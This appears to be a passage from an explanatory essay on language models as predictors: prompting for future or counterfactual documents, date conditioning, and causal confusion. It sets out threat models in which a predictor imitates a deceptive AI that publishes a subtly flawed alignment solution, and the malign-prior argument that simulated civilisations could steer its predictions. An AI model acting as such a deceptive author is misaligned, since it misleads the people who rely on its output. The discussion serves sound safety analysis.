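Drafts can look connected to someone who doesn't know the prompt. Suppose a friend used either the prompt above or one that mentions astronauts, and you think the two are equally likely. The astronaut prompt gives "spaceship" a probability of 0.9, so you expect a spaceship in any one draft with a probability of 0.6. If you see one in the first draft, your probability for the second rises to 0.75, because the astronaut prompt is now more likely. The prompt is a common cause of both drafts, like the radio forecast for Ana and Ben. Changing "spaceship" to "hotel" in the first draft doesn't change the second.

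A Loom user can link the drafts in ordinary ways, such as borrowing an idea from one branch for another or pasting a paragraph across. Either way, the link runs through the writer and the computer, both of which are in our world.

### What goes into the text

If a model's branches have no links of their own, any information in them about another world must have come in some other way. Let $D$ be the training data, $s$ the random choices made during training, $x$ the prompt and $r$ the random numbers used in sampling. For a fixed training procedure and sampling program,

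$$\theta = g(D, s), \qquad y = f(\theta, x, r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the text. The functions $g$ and $f$ are computations that run on machines here.

The training data contain an enormous amount of information about our world, including what people have imagined about other worlds, but they have a cut-off date. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights were fixed before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Without access to the internet or the date, it may name France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A user can correct this by adding a news report to the prompt. Search results work in the same way, because they also become part of the model's input.

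Computation can bring out unnoticed consequences of the data and the prompt, and the random numbers add variety. But the text can't carry more information about a distant world than the data and the prompt did, because of the general limit on local processes. A vivid account of life on Billy's spaceship is therefore evidence about science fiction and its writers. The same limit applies to prompts that ask for documents from the future or an alternative history.

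### How well the picture fits assistants

The tree describes any assistant that samples one token at a time, but developers' later training makes it much narrower. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. If $H$ is the entropy of the whole continuation, measured with natural logarithms, and $N$ is its length, then

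$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

The tree for Billy has an entropy of about 1.16, equivalent to 3.2 equally likely branches. Its branching factor is the square root of 3.2, about 1.8, which is below 2 because the two options at each step aren't equally likely.

Yang and colleagues compared base models with assistants built from them, mostly in the Llama family of openly available models. The assistants' branching factors were generally two to five times lower, and at the start of a reply the difference could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. At those rates, after ten tokens the base model would have about 62 billion effective branches and the assistant about six. In practice, the base model's branching factor also falls as the text grows, because each new token limits what can plausibly follow. When the researchers replaced the opening with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both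 kinds of model and then fell again.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning were narrower still, even at the same length. They also recovered poorly from late changes of direction. When Yang and colleagues resampled one such model's answers from the 25th or the 200th token onward, accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped more from the 200th. Branching early is therefore a better way to get different ideas from a model.

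The narrow paths may already exist in the base model. Yang and colleagues let a large base model write, but had a small assistant model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. The assistant supplied words mostly near the beginning, and the branching factor then fell. The researchers suggest that assistant training works largely by steering a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text. The experiment supports this, though it doesn't show that training changes nothing else. The models were smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, so the exact ratios may not apply to those assistants.

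The simulator picture needs more revision than the tree. When a base model gives "hotel" a probability of 0.7, it is estimating what some writer would put next. Once developers have rewarded the model for being a helpful and consistent character, that probability also reflects what they rewarded. The earlier version of the *Preface* acknowledges that this training upset some of Janus's ideas, and Janus has since turned to studying the personalities of chat models.

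Hidden reasoning also changes the game of 20 questions. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could write down its object in a private monologue before answering. A chatbot that does this and keeps the note in its context has chosen an object much as a person does. If you regenerate its final reply, it should name the same object, but if you restart from before the note, it may choose another.

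## Can a prompt obtain text from a future or counterfactual world?

In 2022, several AI safety researchers proposed using language models to predict documents from worlds that don't exist. For example, a prompt could give the model evidence that it is 2050 and that a research group has just solved a hard problem, and the model would then predict what the group had written. Here, a "world" is a hypothesis to which the model assigns a probability, so no text has to come from another world. A good enough model might predict what people in such a world would write, and the result could be useful even if that world never exists.

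Jermyn (2022) gives one of the more elaborate versions in *Conditioning Generative Models*. The hard problem is AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In Jermyn's prompt, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, tightly controls any chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2 per cent of its income on alignment. These policies last until the year 4000, when researchers publish a textbook with the solution. Others spend a century checking it, and the model has to supply the textbook's contents.

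One commenter called the idea of models simulating entire worlds science fiction, and pointed out that the program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. A model might likewise write the textbook without simulating the 2,000 years, but then it might also skip the research. Jermyn acknowledged that the proposal depends heavily on the model staying accurate under very unusual conditions.

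### Cameras and observations

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues developed the theory in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They describe a predictive model as forecasting what a set of "cameras" will record. For a language model, the cameras are the whole process that turns the world into training data, in which people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. They treat a prompt as text the cameras have recorded. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced that text and predicts what the cameras would record next. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional.

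A prompt conditions a language model on an observation, which is weaker than conditioning on a fact. You can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief could produce the same image by putting a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt can contain a report that claims to solve alignment, but it can't guarantee that the solution works.

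A predictor can also infer earlier events from later ones. If you learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you can infer that the treasure was probably already there yesterday. A prompt therefore selects among whole histories that could have led to the text, rather than adding one change to our world. Which history is most likely depends on what the predictor knows. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text in which Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead.

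*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) presents this as reassuring, because conditioning favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. If you ask for a lot of paperclips, you get a story about someone buying them in a shop, not about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The drawback is that when a text claims a breakthrough, the most likely explanation may be that its author is wrong or joking.

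### The future or a counterfactual present

A page dated 2050 might really be from 2050, or someone might have written it today and made up the date. The second explanation has a large advantage, since everything in the training data dates from before developers stopped collecting. Imagine a predictor that expects one genuine page from 2050 in every million documents, because developers might add to the data later, and 50 pages by present-day writers who pretend to be in 2050. Then

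$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{dated 2050}) = \frac{1}{1+50} \approx 0.02$$

About 98 per cent of the prediction then comes from the imitators.

Hubinger and colleagues call this alternative a counterfactual present, a version of today in which the text exists. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly produced text of this kind, even when a prompt asked for the future. They were undecided about which was preferable, because a predicted future may contain hostile AI systems whose writing nobody should trust, while a predicted present limits you to what someone could plausibly write today. A solution to alignment appearing now would be so unlikely that the model might infer a very strange explanation for it.

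They suggested two ways to get real predictions of the future. Developers could train a model on documents in date order, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text. Or they could tag each training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date in the tag. If tagging left only one in a thousand of the imitations with a false 2050 tag, the genuine share in the example would rise to 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. The model would still have to extrapolate, because its training data would contain no real page with that tag.

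### Early trials with GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues also tried prompts on models that are now several generations old. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", one version of GPT-3.5 began by writing that there was no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and then outlined one. The label changed what kind of document the model predicted, but it didn't make the outline more likely to work. An earlier version of this example used a future date instead of the ARC label. They dropped the date after further tests convinced them that its effect wasn't clearly real.

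In another trial, Hubinger and colleagues asked an older version, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections when it was dated to years without midterms, and one about snow in New York when it was dated July. They took the results as weak evidence that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. The July example suggests to me that the model made little use of the dates.

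### What a date in the prompt changes

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested the effect of dates more carefully. They gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is the less likely option shows where the model's grammar places the present. In 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

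The researchers then used prompts to tell models that it was some other year. Across 351 target years, the models gave the new year when asked in 94.6 per cent of cases, but their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on documents with shifted dates moved the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models. So a model may write that it is 2050 and still use the future tense for 2040. Verb tense is a narrow test, and a model could get it wrong and still make good forecasts, but the result shows that a date in the prompt doesn't make everything in the model match that date.

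Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, tried something close to the tagging proposal. They took an existing model that fills in blanks and trained it further on American texts from 1990 to 2019, each with its year at the front. When they asked it to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it always chose "Obama", whatever the year. Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. For a missing word $F$, the surrounding words $C$ and a year $T$,

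$$P(F \mid C, T) = \frac{P(T \mid F, C)}{P(T \mid C)}\;P(F \mid C)$$

The last factor is how likely the word is when the date is ignored, and for "Obama" it outweighed the others. When Duderstadt and Helm gave the four leading names equal weight, the model matched each president to the right years. It had learned how the texts changed over time, but a plain prompt didn't reveal this. Its 30 year tags end at 2019, so the experiment doesn't show whether tags would work for years outside the training data.

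### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can test prediction directly by training a model only on old text and comparing its predictions with what people wrote later. An ordinary model is unsuitable because its training data may already cover the period being predicted, a problem known as lookahead bias.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on text from before 1931. They then measured how surprising it found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprise here means the number of bits per byte of text:

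$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Talkie, a language model with no knowledge of events after 1930, showed more surprise at descriptions of later events. The surprise rose particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousandth as probable. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and called a second world war unlikely. These are much the guesses one might expect from a person who had read only old books.

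In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on 2,344 events. Its surprise also began to rise around its cut-off date, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat. They then described events to several historical models and asked for details and the year. The best version of TypewriterLM gave a full answer for 6.2 per cent of the events before its cut-off and 0.1 per cent of those after it. Talkie did so for 34.5 per cent of the events before its own cut-off and almost none after it.

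Luo and colleagues traced two answers about later events, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the training data. The library catalogue had listed later volumes of some journals under the year the series began, which was before 1913. Talkie had similar leaks, and an earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. These models were trained on some text from after their cutoff dates, but only because of errors in dating and filtering documents.

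These tests are imperfect measures of foresight. The questions about events test what a model knows, so even a good forecaster could fail them. Surprise depends on style and on how much of a model's training data covers the period, as well as on whether the model predicted the event. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found that surprise at later events rose about as much even in a model whose training data included the test text. Foresight is also easy to overestimate. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar gave models only dates and asked about economic growth. Models that could not have known the answers still scored up to 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5, because they had learned general expectations about different periods.

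Training on old text gives a model a better sense of how people wrote. *Chronologic* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to authentic historical wording and to alternatives. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they gave modern phrasing higher probabilities, and talkie's base model ranked first. But knowledge and size matter a lot in other tasks. In a different set of scores from the same benchmark, the large modern model Kimi K3 got 85.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions, while talkie's conversational version got 6.3.

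A larger model trained on old text might predict later events better than these models do, though *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites earlier work which found that scale alone doesn't stop models from getting worse on text written after their training period. Developers can also train current models to forecast by testing them on news published after their training data ends. A model that becomes good at this could write a useful report about 2050, but the report would still be a forecast based on what people know today, like an economist's.

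### When the model takes the prompt for a prompt

The more improbable an observation is, the more likely it is that someone invented it to get an answer out of a model. Training data contain many prompts, so a predictor can assign this explanation significant probability. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might then continue the document from 2050 with what a person would write to extend the prompt.

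Users could make their prompts more convincing by adding news reports about the discovery or signed statements from experts. But some evidence is much easier to check than to fake. For example, a real page from the future might give the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but a forger who doesn't know them can't supply them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore have more hope for a model that can recognize an invented prompt and still predict what would follow if the prompt were real. They expect developers to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends people's prompts is of little use to customers.

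A model can also draw conclusions about the author from text it has just written. In one of the trials, text-davinci-002 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and ended by stating, correctly, that an AI had written it. When asked for the author at the top of the page, before any of the essay, it gave the name Sophia. The essay may have made an AI author seem more likely, but the model's later training may also have made it more inclined to call itself an AI.

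### When a model's own words count as evidence

Such conclusions are often wrong. In the story about Billy, the predictor became more confident that a science-fiction writer was writing because a random draw had produced the word "spaceship". *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how the same mistake can mislead a model about facts. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention that the expert knew where the prize was.

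Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the records, opening a box always led to a prize, so the model is certain that it will find one. If $a$ is the choice of box,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first figure is right for someone watching the expert, and the second is right for the model, because the model's own choice gives no information about where the prize is.

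Evidence from the world doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their examples, one of five levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. At first, the model gives each lever a 20 per cent chance of being the best. If it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing, the chance that lever 3 is the best should fall to one in 13, or about 8 per cent, because losing is three times as likely on an ordinary lever. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, it also counts the pull as evidence for lever 3, because the expert is six times as likely to pull that lever if it is the best. This outweighs the loss, and the chance rises to 33 per cent.

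In one of three runs, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times, and never tried the best lever. In another, it also stuck mostly to a wrong lever. When Ortega and colleagues had the model treat its own pulls as interventions, it found the best lever in all three runs.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually seen the title page, so the model then continues as if Maxwell were the author. The textbook from the year 4000 would be full of such guesses. If the model randomly samples the sentence "Researchers abandoned this approach in 2310", it may continue as if someone had good reason to write it.

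The prompt can have the same effect. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, so a model that conditions on reaching the goal may draw false conclusions about hidden facts. A model told in advance that it will find the prize still picks each box half the time, and still finds the frog half the time. Similarly, stating in the prompt that the researchers succeeded doesn't supply their findings. The error becomes negligible when the context already contains whatever the expert knew. For instance, if the prompt includes the paper's title page, the model doesn't have to infer the author.

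### Playing as if a worse player will take over

Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. The model makes a wrong assumption about who will make the later choices. In their game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The best plan is therefore to play three diamonds.

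Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and you then ask it for the moves of a winner. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. One who starts with a heart wins half the time. So among the winners,

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

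The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win, because every winner who started that way did so. Its first move would suit a player who chose the remaining moves at random, but the model will choose them itself. It wins two thirds of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players, but it could win all of them by always starting with a diamond. A model writing a long proof might similarly avoid a promising approach because most authors who tried it made a mistake later on.

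More data of the same kind won't correct either error, since the model already predicts its data perfectly. Training it on its own games does help, if you keep only the ones it won. After one round of this it will start with a diamond half the time, after two rounds two thirds of the time, and after three rounds four fifths. The odds of a diamond double with each round, so the model approaches perfect play.

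Douglas and colleagues tested this kind of training on small models. One learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games, and they asked it for winning moves against a random opponent. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Another model learned to open a 15-switch padlock from experts who knew the code. The correct settings of five switches changed every game, so the model could only guess them, but it still predicted that its guesses would work. Training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, cut the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, though the model opened the lock about as often as before (17 per cent of the time, up from 16).

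They think the training that turns base models into assistants probably reduces both errors in a similar way, though they didn't test full-scale language models. The padlock model improved because someone recorded whether the lock had opened. Nobody can check whether a textbook matches what the world will be like in the year 4000, but people can check some of its contents. Jermyn suggested generating several versions of the textbook, comparing them, and running their proofs through a proof checker. A valid proof would still be valid if the model had made up everything about the world it was supposed to come from.

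## Could an agent in a predicted world influence ours through the text?

A predictor that generates Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000 has to infer who wrote it. If it infers that a hostile AI did, it will predict what a hostile AI would write, and people in our world may follow the book's instructions. A separate argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data. Some of these programs contain civilisations, which might try to steer the predictions. Some writers call this an acausal attack, because the attacker sends no signal to its target. In both arguments, a "world" is a hypothesis that a predictor considers, though some versions assume that the world is also real.

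### Who wrote the improbable document?

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that the better a document is, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game had probably been played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 the players were almost certainly computers. They worry most about deceptive AI systems, which pretend to be helpful while pursuing aims of their own. Such a system might publish a solution to alignment that looks right but contains a flaw it can exploit.

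Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a powerful deceptive AI already exists, and that this AI would be sure to publish a convincing solution within the year. Suppose it also thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will publish one. If the prompt contains the title page of a convincing solution, then

$$P(\text{AI wrote it} \mid \text{document}) = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.00001} \approx 0.91$$

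The predictor initially assigned a near-zero probability to the AI's existence, but 91 per cent of its prediction now comes from what the AI would write. That share depends on how likely people were to produce the document.

| Chance that people produce the document | Chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

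The probability that a deceptive AI already exists therefore sets a floor. Users who ask for something less probable than that should expect the AI's version of it. The floor is this high only because the example assumes the AI would certainly produce the document. Hubinger and colleagues defend this assumption by supposing that the AI knows what people will ask for and can arrange the world to match. If the AI would produce the document only one time in a hundred, the floor is a hundred times lower, and the 91 per cent falls to 9 per cent.

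A predictor could imitate a hostile superintelligence if it understands that one could exist and what it might do. Its training data need not contain any text by one, and the predictor need not be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do, and say it would be unwise to follow that researcher's advice. A weak model's imitation would presumably be less dangerous than the real thing, since it could include only tricks the model can think of.

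### Staying above the floor

Users could add details that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. One of the more extreme suggestions is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. These details reduce the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but they don't rule out one that already exists and is faking the news. The predictor's own estimates also matter more than the user's. If it estimates that nuclear war is far less likely than people think, a report of one may be evidence that an AI is deceiving everyone.

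Training only on older text lowers the minimum probability that the predictor assigns to a hidden superintelligence, because that probability then depends on how likely one seemed at the time. A model like talkie, which was trained on almost nothing written after 1930, would presumably assign a very low probability. But such a model also has much less training data, and that data would include nothing about modern machine learning.

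Someone could ask a model for five years of research, put the answer into a new prompt as if it existed today, and then ask for the next five years. However, research that appears overnight is less likely than research that takes five years. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would produce what the first prompt describes, and each round makes the human explanation ten times less likely. If the chance that an AI would produce it stays at 1 in 10,000, the probability that an AI is responsible rises from 9 per cent at the first prompt to 91 per cent at the third.

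Users could instead divide the problem among many separate prompts, each asking for something fairly likely. If each prompt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing text from a hostile AI, a thousand prompts have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The risk doesn't accumulate like this if the predictor already has enough information to determine whether such AIs exist, because then either all the answers come from a hostile AI or none do.

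Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. But they would have to catch nearly all of it, and a predicted AI might get people to write what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend never asking for better work than the model can produce, because an overambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict an AI author and doesn't improve the answer.

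### Does the AI have to exist?

The AI doesn't have to exist for any of this to happen, because the effect depends only on how much weight the model gives to the possibility that it does. The same model with the same prompt gives the same probabilities whether or not a hidden AI exists. If one does exist but the model gives it no weight, the AI gains nothing by this route, though it could still break into the computer.

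Some versions of the story give the AI a more active part. After taking over the future, it makes an enormous number of copies of harmful replies to old prompts, so that an earlier predictor will assign those replies the highest probability. One reader asked how copies in another timeline could change a probability in ours. The predictor's probabilities change only if it predicts that a future AI will make the copies, and the copies themselves have no effect on them.

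If the predictor is accurate, the AI's choice will match the prediction, just as a player's choice does in Newcomb's problem. An AI that follows FDT might therefore think its choice settles what the earlier predictor wrote. This is acausal influence, but its strength depends on how well the predictor can work out the AI's plans from the data it has. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the prediction to be exact. A detailed plan that depends on facts nobody yet knows couldn't reach us this way.

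### Solomonoff induction

The other argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting any sequence of data. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that is $\ell$ bits long has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a sequence $x$ is in proportion to the total weight of the programs that produce it:

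$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ produces } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose you have seen 0101 and want to predict the next digit. One program prints 01 over and over and is 10 bits long. Another prints 0101 and then only 1s, and is 13 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the shorter program counts eight times as much. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 8/9. If the next digit were 1, the shorter program would no longer fit the data, and the longer one would make all further predictions.

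Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. Theorists study it as a standard of good prediction. The programs' weights before any data are called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior.

The weights don't depend on how long a program takes to run. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) considers several programs that could predict what a particular person types next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the person's keyboard. The second takes vastly longer to run, but it could be shorter if the universe began in a simple state, because the first has to spell out the room's many details. A third program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

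To show how such a detour could be the shortest route, Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Ordinary Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, then put a normal Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

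### How a civilisation could steer the prediction

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that agents inside the programs could steer its predictions for their own ends.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and realise that their universe has a large weight in the Solomonoff prior.
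3. They work out which parts of their universe a program would be likely to read out as data.
4. They look for other universes where someone uses the prior to make important decisions, and reproduce the data that person has seen in the places they expect a program to read.
5. When an important decision comes up, they write a false continuation that leads the person to do what they want.

Until the last step, the program predicts correctly, so it keeps its weight while less accurate programs drop out. In an example from Xu, one of the possible programs simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We ourselves could control what it prints by moving iron to and from the Moon. This program is too long to have much weight, but a sophisticated civilisation could look for simpler places to write its message.

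Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Existing versions range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction on which cell to read, for a total of about 16 bytes. For universes with intelligent agents in general, Xu suggests between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a starting pattern of that length that leads to intelligent life.

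### Which program is shorter?

Even a 16-byte program has a weight of only $2^{-128}$, but a program's influence depends on its weight relative to other programs that predict equally well. A few bits of length can change that relative weight greatly. If an honest program takes 1,000 bits and a manipulated one takes 1,005, the manipulated program has about 3 per cent of their combined weight. If it takes 995, it has about 97 per cent.

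The manipulators may be able to save some bits. An honest program that simulates our universe must specify which of its many locations the data come from. The manipulators can ignore nearly all of these locations, since they care only about places where someone is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these figures, the manipulators can concentrate their effort by a factor of between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. A saving of 30 bits would turn odds of 32 to 1 against the 1,005-bit program into odds of more than 33 million to 1 in its favour.

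Other factors count against the manipulated program. For example, it loses about 10 bits if only one civilisation in a thousand would attempt this. The outcome depends on a difference between two lengths that nobody can calculate, so the argument shows how manipulation could happen but not that it would.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then start to lie without an extra instruction to switch. The program specifies only the physics, the starting state and where to read the output. The inhabitants decide to lie, and their decision follows from the physics. Xu is replying to the natural objection that the extra instruction would make such a program longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

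### The same argument without Solomonoff

Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), gives a version that doesn't involve program lengths. Humanity has an honest, superintelligent oracle and must decide whether to fight some aliens or give in to their demands. Humanity asks the oracle which choice the President is more likely to approve of ten years later. By normal reasoning, the answer is war. But the oracle reflects that other civilisations could easily run millions of simulations of this moment to influence oracles like itself, so it is probably in one of them. It also concludes that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President only if it recommends giving in, so it recommends giving in.

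Matolcsi finds two mistakes in this arrangement. First, the humans have better evidence than the oracle that they are not in such a simulation. Someone who only wanted to influence the oracle would have little reason to simulate a farmer in detail, so a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens could reasonably doubt that he is simulated. Second, the humans asked for a probability when they should have considered the stakes. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that it is in a simulation, where only surrender will win approval, and a 1 per cent chance that it is in the real world, where only war will. It will say that surrender has a 99 per cent chance of approval. But if the decision matters a million times as much in the real world, war has an expected value of $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$ and surrender only 0.99.

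The two versions differ mainly in how they count simulations. Matolcsi's simulators outweigh the real world because they run so many copies. In the Solomonoff version, a single simulation can be enough if a short program can specify it. Matolcsi thinks the simpler version causes less confusion, but that probably none of this will matter in practice any time soon.

A Monte Carlo predictor, which estimates probabilities by simulating many worlds and counting, also simplifies the argument. Suppose Alice finds a box with a red button and wants to know whether it makes ice cream. The predictor finds 1,000 simulated worlds that fit what she knows, and the box makes ice cream in 400 of them, so its estimate is 40 per cent. Now suppose 300 more worlds match, in which hostile creatures know that the real box would release creatures like them, and so give the Alice in their own world a box that does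 make ice cream. The estimate rises to 700 out of 1,300, or 54 per cent, and the real Alice may press the button. The creatures would influence her without leaving the simulation or breaking into the computer. Like Solomonoff induction, this predictor would need far too much computing power to build, at least if it had to simulate whole worlds in detail.

### Could the manipulators work out what to write?

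The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), objects that the manipulators live in a universe that a program can simulate, and no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they can't find out exactly what someone who uses it would do. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but practical methods have to favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe where life evolves and then simulates other universes would be extremely slow.

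Suppose we penalize each doubling of a program's running time as much as one extra bit of length. The penalty is then about 332 bits for a program that takes $10^{100}$ steps and about 40 bits for one that takes a trillion. The difference of more than 290 bits is far larger than the 30 or 40 bits that the manipulators might save by choosing their targets. So nostalgebraist thinks the manipulators can't reason about the Solomonoff prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the faster methods that they can reason about.

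The manipulators might also have to simulate themselves. If they simulate someone in another universe who uses a predictor that runs the manipulators' universe, their simulation has to include the predictor, which includes the manipulators. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the innermost copy of the manipulators reaches the moment when the predictor reads its message, that moment is long past for the manipulators, and they can't change what they wrote.

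One reply is that the agents don't need an exact simulation. An expert among ten advising a government can guess which arguments will persuade it without creating a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Chess programs can also model opponents who are modeling them, even when the programs treat moves far ahead as random. nostalgebraist answers that small errors can have large effects. For example, a theory of flight that ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing can get the overall result badly wrong. Here each approximation contains a rougher one, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. Without a model of these nested approximations, it is hard to tell which side is right.

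The manipulators would also have to use computing power that they could devote to things they value in their own universe. Xu thinks this might still be worthwhile if one investigation lets them influence many universes. That is less likely if they have to reproduce each universe's history precisely.

Other critics doubt that the manipulators could find the right place to write. The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot tell from inside it which of its features the program prints, so they would be guessing. They may also evolve too late to control the simplest places, such as a cell that the program reads from the first moment. Defenders reply that an honest program faces similar difficulties, since a particular camera on Earth is also an unlikely thing for a program to read. The manipulators can write in many places at once, and they only need a program to be more likely to read one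 of those places than the camera.

### Competition and refusal

If many civilisations try to steer the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, just as the foresters' possible partners might cancel out in acausal trade. Xu replies that weights fall so quickly with length that one simple universe could dominate, and that few civilisations may care about any given decision. Even 100 equally influential rivals could share the opportunity if each acted with a probability of 1 per cent. This lowers each one's weight by about 7 bits but gives it, on average, one hundredth of the available resources, which might be vast.

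This arrangement requires them all to choose the same plan without any contact. It also doesn't help the predictor's user, who gets a manipulated answer whichever of them succeeds.

A person might also refuse to be influenced, just as the foresters could refuse to give in to threats. In the discussion of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a commenter suggested that the malign prior might be a similar problem that a better decision theory could solve. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose, and that manipulated beliefs feel to the agent like any others. Refusal helps against a demand you can recognise and ignore, but much less against a prediction that a poisonous plant is safe to eat.

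### A critic who changed position

Wyeth originally thought no attack was involved, because if an ideal predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, we should presumably take that seriously too. Wyeth partly changed position after talking to several researchers at a conference who study the theory of agents.

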